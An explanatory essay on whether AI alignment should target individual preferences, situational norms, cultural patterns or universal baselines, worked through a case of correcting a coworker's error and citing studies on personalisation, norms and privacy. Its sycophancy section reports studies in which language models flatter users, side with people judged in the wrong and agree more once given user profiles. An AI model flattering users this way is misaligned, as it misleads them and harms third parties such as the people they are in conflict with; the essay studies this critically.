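# Which level of human judgment should AI alignment target: individual preferences, situational norms, cultural patterns or normative baselines?

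## Four levels at which behaviour can be judged desirable

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as people think they should. Many of these systems are assistants built on large language models, which learn from large bodies of text and can then answer questions, draft documents and give advice. Developers train these assistants partly on human judgments of which behaviour is good, and people make those judgments at different social scales. Individuals have preferences, workplaces have expectations about how staff behave, populations differ on average in what they value and how they talk to each other, and some moral standards are meant to apply to everyone. A developer who calls a system "aligned" with human judgment may mean any of these four levels, and they can require different behaviour in the same case.

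Suppose a coworker has just presented a wrong figure to the team. A user who values honesty asks an assistant whether to correct it immediately, in front of everyone. The local custom favours indirect feedback.

If the assistant serves the user's individual preference, it helps the user speak up, perhaps by suggesting a plain, friendly sentence.

If the AI follows the situational norm, its advice depends on what people in that meeting expect of a colleague. Often they will expect a quiet word afterwards. *The Feeling of “Face” in Confucian Society* reviews research which found that someone who has to give a friend negative feedback does better to give it privately, because an audience adds to the loss of "face", a person's public standing. But at a final check before a product launch in the same company, colleagues might expect anyone who spots an error to point it out at once, and the AI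 would then advise speaking up.

At the cultural level, the assistant starts from how a population tends to handle criticism. Communication researchers distinguish "low-context" cultures, where the words carry the whole meaning, from "high-context" ones, where listeners infer much of it. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) links the high-context style to more indirectness and more softening of anything that imposes on the other person. In an earlier comparison, summarised in *A cross-cultural study of the effect of parental bonding on the perception*, Americans more often reported criticising directly or through constructive suggestions, but also angrily and sarcastically. Japanese respondents more often reported hiding their dissatisfaction, hinting at it, joking about it or telling a third person. So the cultural answer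 for Japan may be a hint or a go-between rather than a private but frank conversation. But according to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), English speakers may not notice an indirect Japanese disagreement when it is translated literally.

A normative baseline is a minimal standard that holds for everyone. It barely restricts the choice of venue, but it rules out assuring the coworker that the figure was right. It also rules out silence if the error could seriously hurt someone, for example because the figure is a drug dose. Otherwise, the user may speak up, wait or hint.

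People do bring questions like this to language models. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) describes wide use of them for advice on workplace communication, boundaries and family disagreements. The levels can conflict in practice. *CAReDiO* (2025), which presents a method for tuning models to particular cultures, includes a sample exchange with someone who had struggled with honesty since childhood and wanted to become more honest. The model tuned to Chinese culture answered that social harmony puts the relationship ahead of blunt truth, and that people balance their own values with those of the community. The person had stated a personal aim, and the answer partly described a population. This is a single illustrative sample, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

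### Values, norms and moral judgments

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) examines how research on language models specifies what counts as socially desirable behaviour. Dönmez and Falenska, both at the University of Stuttgart, draw on sociology and psychology to distinguish "values", "norms" and "morals", terms that are often used interchangeably.

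On this account, values are abstract goals that people carry from one situation to the next, such as equality. Norms are expectations about proper conduct in a particular role or context, such as disclosing one's sources, and they limit how people may pursue their goals there. Groups maintain norms through upbringing, coordination and penalties. Moral judgments are verdicts of right and wrong, such as that lying is wrong, and they turn some norms into moral matters. They carry more obligation than most everyday norms, and people use them to justify praise, blame and even exclusion.

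Honesty is a value in this sense because it can matter at work or in school, in sport or politics, with family or with strangers. Schwartz (2023) uses it as an example in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*. He writes that people rank their values and that almost any act involves a trade-off between several of them. Among the ten basic values in his theory, "honest" belongs to benevolence, which is care for the people one deals with often, while "politeness" belongs to conformity, which is restraint from acts that would upset others or break social expectations. The user in the example very likely cares about both, and saying that they prize honesty means that they rank it above politeness. The individual level therefore already involves some weighing of values, even before colleagues or culture are considered.

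Norms are harder to infer from what individuals want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person believes ought to be done from what they believe others think ought to be done, and notes that often only the second belief affects behaviour. In one study it cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, everyone in the user's office might privately welcome open correction but assume that the others would be mortified. A survey of preferences and a month of watching meetings would then support opposite advice.

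The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the boundary between norms and morals among the field's open questions. Some theorists hold that moral and conventional norms differ in kind, others that they differ only in the emotions that accompany them. If emotion is the only difference, a developer will find it harder to tell a universal minimal morality from a local custom that people feel strongly about.

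### The four levels and their frameworks

Dönmez and Falenska use "sociobehavioral desirability" to mean how good or acceptable people consider a behaviour, as shaped by values, norms and moral judgments. They distinguish four levels at which people judge it: individual preferences, situational norms, cultural patterns and broader normative baselines. For each level, they point to established frameworks from social science and moral philosophy, and they add frameworks that connect one level with another. The table lists the main frameworks and what each could contribute to the coworker case.

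| Level | Frameworks | What they capture | In the coworker case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Rokeach Value Survey; Social Value Orientation | How a person ranks values; how a person trades their own benefit against other people's | How high the user ranks honesty; how much they weigh the coworker's embarrassment |
| Situational | Bicchieri's social norms framework | What people expect others to do, and to approve of, in a setting | What the team expects when someone gets a figure wrong |
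| Cultural | Hofstede's cultural dimensions; World Values Survey | Average differences between populations | How directly people in that country tend to criticise |
| Universal | Gert's common morality | Minimal moral rules for everyone | No deception, no serious harm |
| Individual and universal | Schwartz's basic values; Moral Foundations Theory | Shared dimensions that people and groups weight differently | Honesty against politeness, care against respect for authority |

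The rows overlap, and Dönmez and Falenska's two lists classify some entries differently. In the shorter list, Bicchieri's framework connects the individual and cultural levels, and the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys, falls between the cultural and the universal. In the longer list, Bicchieri's framework connects individuals with situational norms, and the survey is simply cultural. Neither list has a row for the situation alone. Perhaps that is to be expected, since a norm in a meeting consists largely of what the people there expect of one another.

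The frameworks also disagree about what a value is. In Rokeach's survey, people rank 18 desired end-states and, separately, 18 preferred ways of acting. Dönmez and Falenska think this could help a system separate what a user wants from how the user prefers to get it. But Schwartz finds "neither conceptual nor empirical support" for counting ways of acting as a separate class of value, and he criticises Rokeach's list for leaving out tradition and power. Rokeach counts honesty as a way of acting, so in the example, an assistant built on his scheme might treat the user's frankness as a matter of style and look for a gentler route to the same end. On Schwartz's scheme, frankness can be part of what the user wants.

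Hofstede's dimensions need the most care because they describe countries rather than individuals. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls working with more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. He first tried to analyse them person by person, but they made much more sense when he compared countries' average answers. His dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how a society handles inequality), rest on questions whose answers correlate across countries. Across individuals, the same answers usually do not correlate, and may even correlate in the opposite direction. He therefore calls it a common error to apply a country's score to a person in it. The user in the example, for instance, prizes plain speaking while living among people who favour indirect feedback.

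The bridging frameworks are meant to describe both what people share and how they differ. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, arranges ten values in a circle where neighbours, such as tradition and conformity, support each other and opposites, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. He reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations, though individuals differ considerably in which values they put first. Researchers in 18 countries also added survey items for values they thought were missing, but the analysis revealed no further basic value. Moral Foundations Theory similarly describes moral concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, that recur across groups in different proportions. Either framework can describe the user and the coworker in the same terms without implying that they agree.

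### What a system does and the standard it is held to

Dönmez and Falenska also separate the behavioural target, what the system should do, from the normative concept, the standard that makes that behaviour desirable. Safety, fairness, low toxicity and personalisation are targets, while values, norms, morals and preferences are concepts. In the coworker case, the target might be good advice on when and how to criticise a colleague. Two developers could agree on that target, and even use the same test questions, but still build assistants that give opposite advice because one judges the advice by the user's preference and the other by the norms of the office. If a developer claims success but names only the target, readers can't tell which of the two assistants was built.

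They reviewed 281 papers and found that researchers frequently treated values and morals as targets in their own right, which suggests that the confusion is common. They ask researchers whose only evidence is general preferences to avoid grander terms such as "human values" unless they can justify the step from preferences to values.

Whether a standard is binding is also a separate question from how many people follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. People commonly brush their teeth in the morning, but not because others expect them to. Among the Ik, one anthropologist described starving hunters who hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. They rarely shared, but they must still have felt bound by the norm, because they went to such trouble to avoid situations that called for sharing.

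The phrase "normative baseline" can blur the difference between what people endorse and what everyone must do. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, use it for the typical ranking of values in surveys across many societies, against which a particular group can be compared. In the four-level account, the baseline is a claim about what everyone must do, such as avoid deceiving others, and agreement alone doesn't establish it. Agreement doesn't make a norm good either. Dönmez and Falenska warn that social norms and group preferences can encode exclusion or domination, and they want designers to keep describing a pattern separate from endorsing it.

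### How human judgments enter a model

The usual training procedure starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers have it write two or more responses to the same prompt and ask human raters which is best. Response A might advise the user to speak up in the meeting, while response B might advise waiting and talking to the coworker alone. Many such choices make up the preference data.

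From these data developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every response a numerical score, r. The common method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring B to A depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Two options with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being chosen, and as the gap widens, the higher-scoring option's chance approaches 1. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If seven raters in ten choose the private conversation, the best-fitting gap for that pair is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85.

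Developers then train the assistant on the scores. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for changing the assistant too much. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The assistant is then evaluated, for instance on new comparisons, on prompts that invite harmful answers, or against survey responses from some population.

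This procedure records a prompt, some responses and a choice, but not the level at which the rater judged. A rater who picked the private conversation may personally dislike confrontation, may have been thinking of what their own office expects, may come from a place where most people are indirect, or may believe that it is wrong to humiliate somebody. The entry is the same in each case. Dönmez and Falenska similarly observe that research on preference optimisation typically captures values, norms and morals only indirectly, through ratings. Testing the assistant on new choices by the same raters doesn't help much, since it shows whether the assistant satisfies them but not why.

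A developer can write the intended level into the instructions for raters, but must choose it first. Dönmez and Falenska argue that social science can clarify how values, norms and moral judgments work and how to measure them, but cannot determine which of them should govern a system. That choice requires explicit justification and, where appropriate, deliberation in which people take part and can hold the decision-makers to account. One survey could confirm that the user ranks honesty first, and another that the team expects a private word, but the assistant would still need a reason to act on one rather than the other.

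Their practical advice is not quite as neutral, because it ranks the levels. They suggest a universal floor, local norms of interaction above it, and personalisation within those bounds, so a user's wishes count only inside limits that others have set. The frameworks in the table cannot be used to justify this arrangement.

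## The case for individual preferences

Advocates of individual alignment give priority to the level that Dönmez and Falenska rank last. They argue that because the assistant works for the user, the user's own standard should decide what counts as a good answer unless there is a specific reason to override it.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues against the usual training procedure, which merges the choices of a few thousand raters into one reward model and applies it to everybody. The result suits an "average user" who may not exist. Some people want a short definition and others want an example. A programmer fixing live code needs a different explanation from a student meeting the same concept for the first time. None of them is wrong about what a good explanation is, so a developer who treats their disagreement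 as noise loses information about what each of them wanted.

### The argument from heterogeneity

The more things users differ on, the fewer of them a system that follows the majority will fully suit. Suppose that 60% of users want direct answers, 60% want informal ones and 60% want short ones, and that these preferences are independent of each other. The system would suit only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of users in all three respects, and about 6% would be in the minority on all three. With ten such preferences, fewer than 1% of users would get everything they want. Real preferences are probably correlated, which would raise these figures. But Gârbacea's point that someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets an assistant that is wrong for them in every respect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

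Individualists expect that building a separate system for each country, age group or political party would help only a little, because people in the same group also differ, and a system that assumes otherwise will stereotype them.

The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on how much people differ, because a norm that most of the user's colleagues share is still someone else's. The user in the coworker example may already know that the office prefers hints, and they will have to live with their colleagues' reaction. An assistant that replaces their preference with the local custom without telling them has made the decision for them. Gârbacea adds, on fairness, that the norms aggregated models impose come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated populations, so the people least like those populations have the most to gain from personalisation.

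She also calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Users with minority preferences get better answers, and everyone else keeps the answers they already liked. That may be right if we consider only the effects on users.

### Fitting a system to one person

The developer first needs evidence about the person, which can come from past conversations, the person's edits and ratings, or a questionnaire.

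The simplest way to use this evidence is to put it in the prompt, as a short profile or as extracts from earlier conversations, which leaves the model unchanged. But a long history has to be summarised to fit, and Gârbacea thinks prompts change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its way of reasoning.

The alternative is a personal reward model. One common design splits the score of a response y into a part that all users share and a part that belongs to user u:

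r_u(y) = s(y) + d_u(y)

The gap in r_u then predicts this user's choices, as the gap in r did for raters in general. In the earlier example, the shared gap was about 0.85 in favour of the private conversation. If this user would choose speaking up nine times in ten, their total gap must be about −2.2, so the personal part must be about −3. Few people make enough comparisons for a developer to estimate that part from their choices alone. Developers can instead represent each user as a point in a space learned from many users, where people with similar preferences lie close together. A new user's first few choices give a rough position, and the system estimates their other preferences from those of nearby users. Developers can also train a small set of extra weights for each user and leave the main model unchanged.

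Either way, most of what a system knows about someone is irrelevant to any particular question. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) address this by selecting the values relevant to each question. Their users fill in a 57-item questionnaire that yields a score u for each of the 19 values in the newer version of Schwartz's theory. A positive score means the value matters more to this person than their other values do on average. A language model then rates each value's relevance r to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies u by r. The following table shows this calculation for the coworker case, using invented scores.

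| Value | Importance to the user (u) | Relevance to the question (r) | u × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability (being someone others can rely on) | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Caring | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Preservation of nature | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people) | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |

The system picks the two values with the highest products, here dependability and caring, and prompts the model to base its advice on them. It also lists relevant values with negative scores as low priorities. Nature is this user's top value, but the system leaves it out because it is irrelevant to the meeting. The assistant would probably suggest correcting the figure on the spot, but kindly.

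### Does personalisation work?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method with questionnaires from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans, choosing 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone seeks advice and two values conflict. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered held-out scenarios for every profile, giving about 20,000 answers per method. Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The main measure is the rank correlation ρ between those ratings and the user's profile, where 1 means the same order of priorities and 0 means no relationship. A separate automated judge scored how well each answer's reasoning supported its advice.

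| What the model had to work with | ρ | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile of 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Only the selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus extra weights trained for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information barely helped, as an individualist would predict. But the model may have used it poorly, and the deliberately varied profiles may have made group membership less informative than it is among ordinary users. More surprisingly, the full profile did worse than about two well-chosen values. The first four methods ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model.

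Human readers noticed a smaller change. When 51 people rated the values expressed in answers, selecting values in the prompt raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The study measured whether an answer matched a profile and deliberately did not measure whether the user liked it. It therefore shows that a system can express a person's priorities, but not whether doing so gives that person better advice. The method also worked less well for people who prioritise power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults.

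In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) studied whether people see the same values in the same text. They had 1,079 Americans each rate how strongly 30 posts from the social network X expressed the 19 values, covering 5,211 posts in all. Even after training and a screening test, the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201. This measure is strict because many ratings were zero and a small change can reorder the whole list of values, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute numbers.

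An individual's ratings correlated at 0.260 with the average of the other raters, at 0.165 with an unmodified GPT-4o, and at 0.294 with a version fine-tuned on posts that people largely agreed about. To personalise the predictions, each rater also answered 25 calibration questions, chosen because answers to them had varied informatively in a pilot study. A statistical model that combined these answers with the fine-tuned model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.334 with the individual's ratings.

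The personalised model beat the consensus, but about three-quarters of its improvement over the unmodified GPT-4o came from learning what people agree on, and only a quarter from learning about the individual. This supports a reward with a shared and a personal part more than it supports dropping the shared part. The test also used new posts but the same raters, and seeing a value in a post is different from wanting an assistant to act on it.

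The findings are a problem for the value-selection method, in which one shared model selects the values relevant to a question. If people see different values in the same post, they may well see different values in the same dilemma. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge this and suggest personalising the relevance ratings too.

### Sycophancy

An assistant that adapts to its user may become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people on 11,587 prompts and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts by people whom other members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

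Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Compared with criticism, endorsement made people feel more in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Yet they rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more inclined to come back. Training an assistant on what its users like could therefore favour endorsement even when it makes them less willing to repair a relationship. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

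Giving a model information about the user can make its advice more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 US students. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice in three of five models, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The other two showed no significant change.

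*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement with the user only when the context called for correction or pushback. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile of someone else changed the rate little, so the increase seems to come from the fit between profile and user. The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the figure measures the models' susceptibility rather than how often they agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

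Supporters of personalisation have several replies to the concern about flattery. Gârbacea excludes factual accuracy from personalisation, so a model following that approach would not confirm a wrong figure to please a user. The models that Cheng and colleagues compared with people had no user profiles, so one-size-fits-all training evidently produces plenty of flattery on its own. The effect of a profile also ranged from 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini to 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, which suggests that a model can use a profile without flattering the user much more.

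People don't always reward flattery, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preference data and calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points in two of the datasets but only 1.5 in the third, Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study diverse values. For unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, raters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website vote for the better answer, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their raters and questions as well as their instructions, but what people reward seems to depend partly on how they are asked.

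These replies seem strong on questions with a factual answer, but values are harder. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, distinguishes accepting a user's false facts and false memories from going along with exaggerated value claims. A personalised assistant should take its user's values seriously, but no fact determines how far it should go along with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) themselves write in the preprint of their study that ideal behaviour will vary across individuals, contexts and cultures.

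Small choices of wording can affect whether a model agrees with users when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write a grading rubric for "user-centricity", the rubric rewarded answers that treated users as the authority on their own situation. They trained a small model on 20 rubrics picked as likely to encourage sycophancy, including this one, and it scored 2.95 points higher on inappropriate agreement than when trained on rubrics for the opposite values.

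### Momentary and reflective preferences

People may choose something in the moment that they would not endorse after thinking about it. A user who is irritated with a coworker in a meeting might pick the answer that encourages correcting the coworker publicly, then wish a week later that the assistant had asked about the irritation.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest a gap of this kind but don't measure it, because the researchers report no second rating from participants who had learned that the chatbot was built to agree. But participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so their good ratings may have rested on a mistake, and people tend to revise their judgments when they discover such mistakes.

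Gârbacea takes the problem seriously, partly because it threatens her argument from autonomy. She accepts that autonomy requires being able to form, question and revise preferences as well as having them satisfied, and that a system which fits someone's current preferences too well could lock them in. Her answer is to model preferences in more detail. Some, such as preferred style, are fairly stable, while others should change with urgency or risk, and a system can track the two kinds separately. People also have preferences about their preferences. For instance, many would rather not live in a filter bubble, and an assistant could learn this and act on it.

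Value profiles offer a more concrete answer. They come from questionnaires in which people describe priorities that should outlast any particular quarrel, so they are a better guide than a click made on impulse. But they are still self-descriptions, and a user who scores high on honesty might decide, after thinking about a particular coworker and meeting, that a private word was better. Defenders of situational norms argue that even a carefully considered preference may be the wrong target.

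### Effects on other people

The claim that personalisation makes nobody worse off has a weakness: it compares only users with users, and the coworker has no place in the user's reward model. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other participants. *When the market asks no price* summarises results from the ELEPHANT benchmark, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. The user and the coworker could therefore both ask the same assistant about the meeting and both come away feeling vindicated.

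Gârbacea replies by sorting behaviours according to whom they affect. Style, tone and length mainly affect the user, so the user should decide them. Standards for accuracy and harm to others stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between, and there she would allow personalisation with safeguards. This works well for explanations of calculus but less well for the coworker case, because if the assistant drafts the correction, its tone affects the coworker at least as much as the user. Much of the advice people seek is about other people, and individual values matter most in that kind of advice.

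Supporters of targeting individual preferences could add that most users care about other people, so an assistant that follows a considerate user's values will be considerate too. But this protects others, such as a coworker, only as much as the user cares about them, and a flattering answer can make the user care less.

### Users who supply little data

Most people give a system little data to learn from. Jain and colleagues note that users in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, average only 2.5 conversation turns each. Their own participants averaged 90 queries over two weeks. Even with that much data, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred participants' political views somewhat accurately in only 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini in 71%. When the models inferred the views correctly, their explanations of political topics also moved towards those views, by roughly a quarter to half a point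 on a four-point scale. More data can therefore make a system both better informed about users and more inclined to mirror them.

Gârbacea thinks good design can solve the shortage. A system can start from what it has learned about other users, ask a few well-chosen questions, and check with the user when it is unsure. She cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks, and notes that a few examples per user are enough for some improvement there. Twenty-five calibration questions were enough for Epstein and colleagues to beat the consensus, which also supports her view. But their raters were paid to answer, and the questions didn't cover some values, including power and humility.

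A fuller profile is also more sensitive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want informed consent that users can withdraw, and they warn that someone could use a profile to write messages designed to persuade the user it describes. Some users will reasonably refuse to provide one. For them, and for people who rarely use the assistant, the personal part of the reward stays close to zero. The reward then comes almost entirely from the shared part, so they get an assistant built for the average user.

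## The case for situational norms

An assistant that knows little about its user may still know a lot about the setting. It can tell a launch check from a weekly meeting, or an email to a doctor from an email to an employer. Defenders of situational norms think that what people expect of each other in a setting is often the better standard, even when the assistant knows exactly what its user wants. Those expectations also protect people other than the user, such as coworkers.

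### What makes something a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has proposed a test for whether a group has a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her account is that people follow a norm because they prefer to, provided they believe two things. The first is that enough others conform in the kind of situation the norm covers, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second is that enough others expect them to conform, and might penalise them if they didn't, which she calls a normative expectation. People differ in how many others count as enough. A norm exists when enough people have this conditional preference, and they act on it when they hold both beliefs.

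In the coworker case, suppose everyone on the team has seen colleagues save corrections until after the meeting and thinks the others would disapprove of a public one. The team has a norm of private correction if most of them would start speaking up once those beliefs changed, but only a shared habit if they would wait anyway because they hate confrontation. At the launch check, the same test may reveal a norm of public correction.

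The user's own preference may be conditional in the same way. Someone who values frankness might still wait to correct someone if nobody else in the room corrects people publicly. If a personal reward model records only the choice and not the expectations behind it, it could lead to bad advice as soon as the user changes jobs.

Norms matter most where people can gain by breaking them, unlike conventions such as a shared sign language, where nobody gains by deviating alone. A user who corrects the coworker publicly may look sharp at the coworker's expense, but if everybody did this, everybody would be worse off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes how people rank the outcomes, and the table applies her ranking to the user.

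| What the user does | What the coworker does | User's ranking without the norm | User's ranking with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects privately | Corrects privately | Second | Best |
| Corrects publicly | Corrects privately | Best | Third |
| Corrects publicly | Corrects publicly | Third | Second |
| Corrects privately | Corrects publicly | Worst | Worst |

Without the norm, the user is better off going public whatever the coworker does. The norm makes it best for the user to do what the coworker does, so the team can settle into a pattern where everyone goes public or one where no one does, depending on what members expect of each other. An assistant that persuades several members to go public could therefore end the norm for the whole team.

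Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms differently, requiring that a significant share of the group actually hold the relevant attitude and that a significant share know this. An office where everybody wrongly assumes that the others disapprove of open correction has a norm against it by Bicchieri's definition but not by theirs. The economists Krupka and Weber measured norms in Bicchieri's sense by asking people how socially appropriate an action was and paying them for matching the most common answer. The payment gave people a reason to report the shared view instead of their own.

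### Preferences as evidence of a standard

Bicchieri describes how norms work, but that alone doesn't give a developer a reason to build them into an assistant. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they argue that preferences are the wrong target.

They point out that preferences can be incomplete. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives every option a number. If the two options had equal numbers, a slight improvement to either would decide the choice, but in hard choices it often doesn't.

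Preferences also change. When people change their minds because they have learned something, an assistant can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. But when people take up new ways of life or adapt to bad circumstances, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences alone cannot determine which set a system should serve, and they warn that optimising for current preferences risks manipulating them.

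One argument for situational norms is that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. This applies to preference data too, because raters usually don't report what they would enjoy as users. They apply a standard, such as how well a response follows instructions or whether it is harmless, and their choices are evidence of what that standard requires. If seven raters in ten choose the response that advises a private conversation, the developer has learned something about what counts as good advice. On this view, alignment should target the standard rather than the preferences themselves. This reading fits raters who work from written criteria better than it fits the open voting in Chatbot Arena.

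Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. For narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people readily trade cost against comfort, a single reward score may be enough, but a general-purpose assistant needs an ideal of good assistance. In their sketch, a good assistant admits it is unsure what the user wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option in a hard choice. It leaves room for the user's values to change, and it respects other people. If an angry user wants to harm someone, the assistant might try to talk the user out of it or refuse to help.

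The proposal is less conformist than it sounds because the relevant role is the assistant's. The team's norm concerns what colleagues owe each other, so a good assistant might explain it, describe how a public correction would affect the coworker, and then help the user speak up anyway. Gârbacea's autonomy argument is weaker against this version, especially since the assistant still has to learn what each user wants. But two developers can then both claim to follow situational norms while one's assistant enforces office customs and the other's helps users break them.

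### The theory of appropriateness

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question the idea of alignment itself. They argue that societies work even though their members want different things, because societies have ways of preventing and resolving conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the view that people share some deep objective and merely misunderstand each other. Aligning everyone to one objective could mean that one group imposes its values on the rest.

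Appropriateness depends on context. An assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. Rules about what is appropriate are also often arbitrary, because a group could have settled on different ones. People maintain these rules through approval and disapproval, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctions. By their definition, a behaviour is a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it among strangers, and a pattern is conventional when people repeat it because of precedent. Among friends and families, shared history matters more. For instance, friends may take turns paying for dinner.

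This suggests looking for the team's norm in people's reactions, such as who winces at a public correction and who gets thanked for correcting someone privately. Bicchieri would look at their expectations instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to theories that rest on sanctions alone because people often conform even when nobody could catch them. Leibo and colleagues count any expression of approval or disapproval as a sanction, which reduces the problem. Still, an assistant that learns only from visible reactions could miss a norm that nobody breaks.

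Leibo and colleagues agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that individual preferences aren't basic and that different AI systems should meet different standards. Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, however, is mostly about how standards arise and what keeps them stable, and they note that the same process can stabilise bad behaviour. Because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that the people concerned could agree to, they can reject a norm even if everyone enforces it.

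### Privacy

Situational norms can be fine-grained, as they are for privacy. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends more on whether information is shared according to the norms of its context than on whether it is kept secret. For example, a patient's test results may go to their doctor but not to their employer.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied such judgments for AI agents, which can read a user's files and send messages for them. In one scenario, an aid worker asks the agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One response included only this information, while the other added medical notes about malnourished children and a breastfeeding mother. All three annotators preferred the first, though the same notes would have been appropriate in an email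 to a clinic.

Language models wrote 1,350 scenarios of this kind, each with two candidate responses. The 599 annotators, who mostly judged six scenarios each, marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant. They then chose the better response and explained why. Tamber and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

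κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The chance figures below follow from the other two columns.

| Judgment | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is better | 78.1% | about 44% | 0.606 |
| Whether a response leaks | 78.4% | about 51% | 0.558 |
| Whether a response omits something | 75.8% | about 72% | 0.120 |

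Annotators from more than 20 countries largely agreed about what the agent should have withheld, but their agreement about what it should have included was barely above chance. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in only 16.5% of responses. Another possible explanation is that the annotators couldn't see the files the agent had read. Either may be right, but the data support a shared standard for leaks much better than one for omissions.

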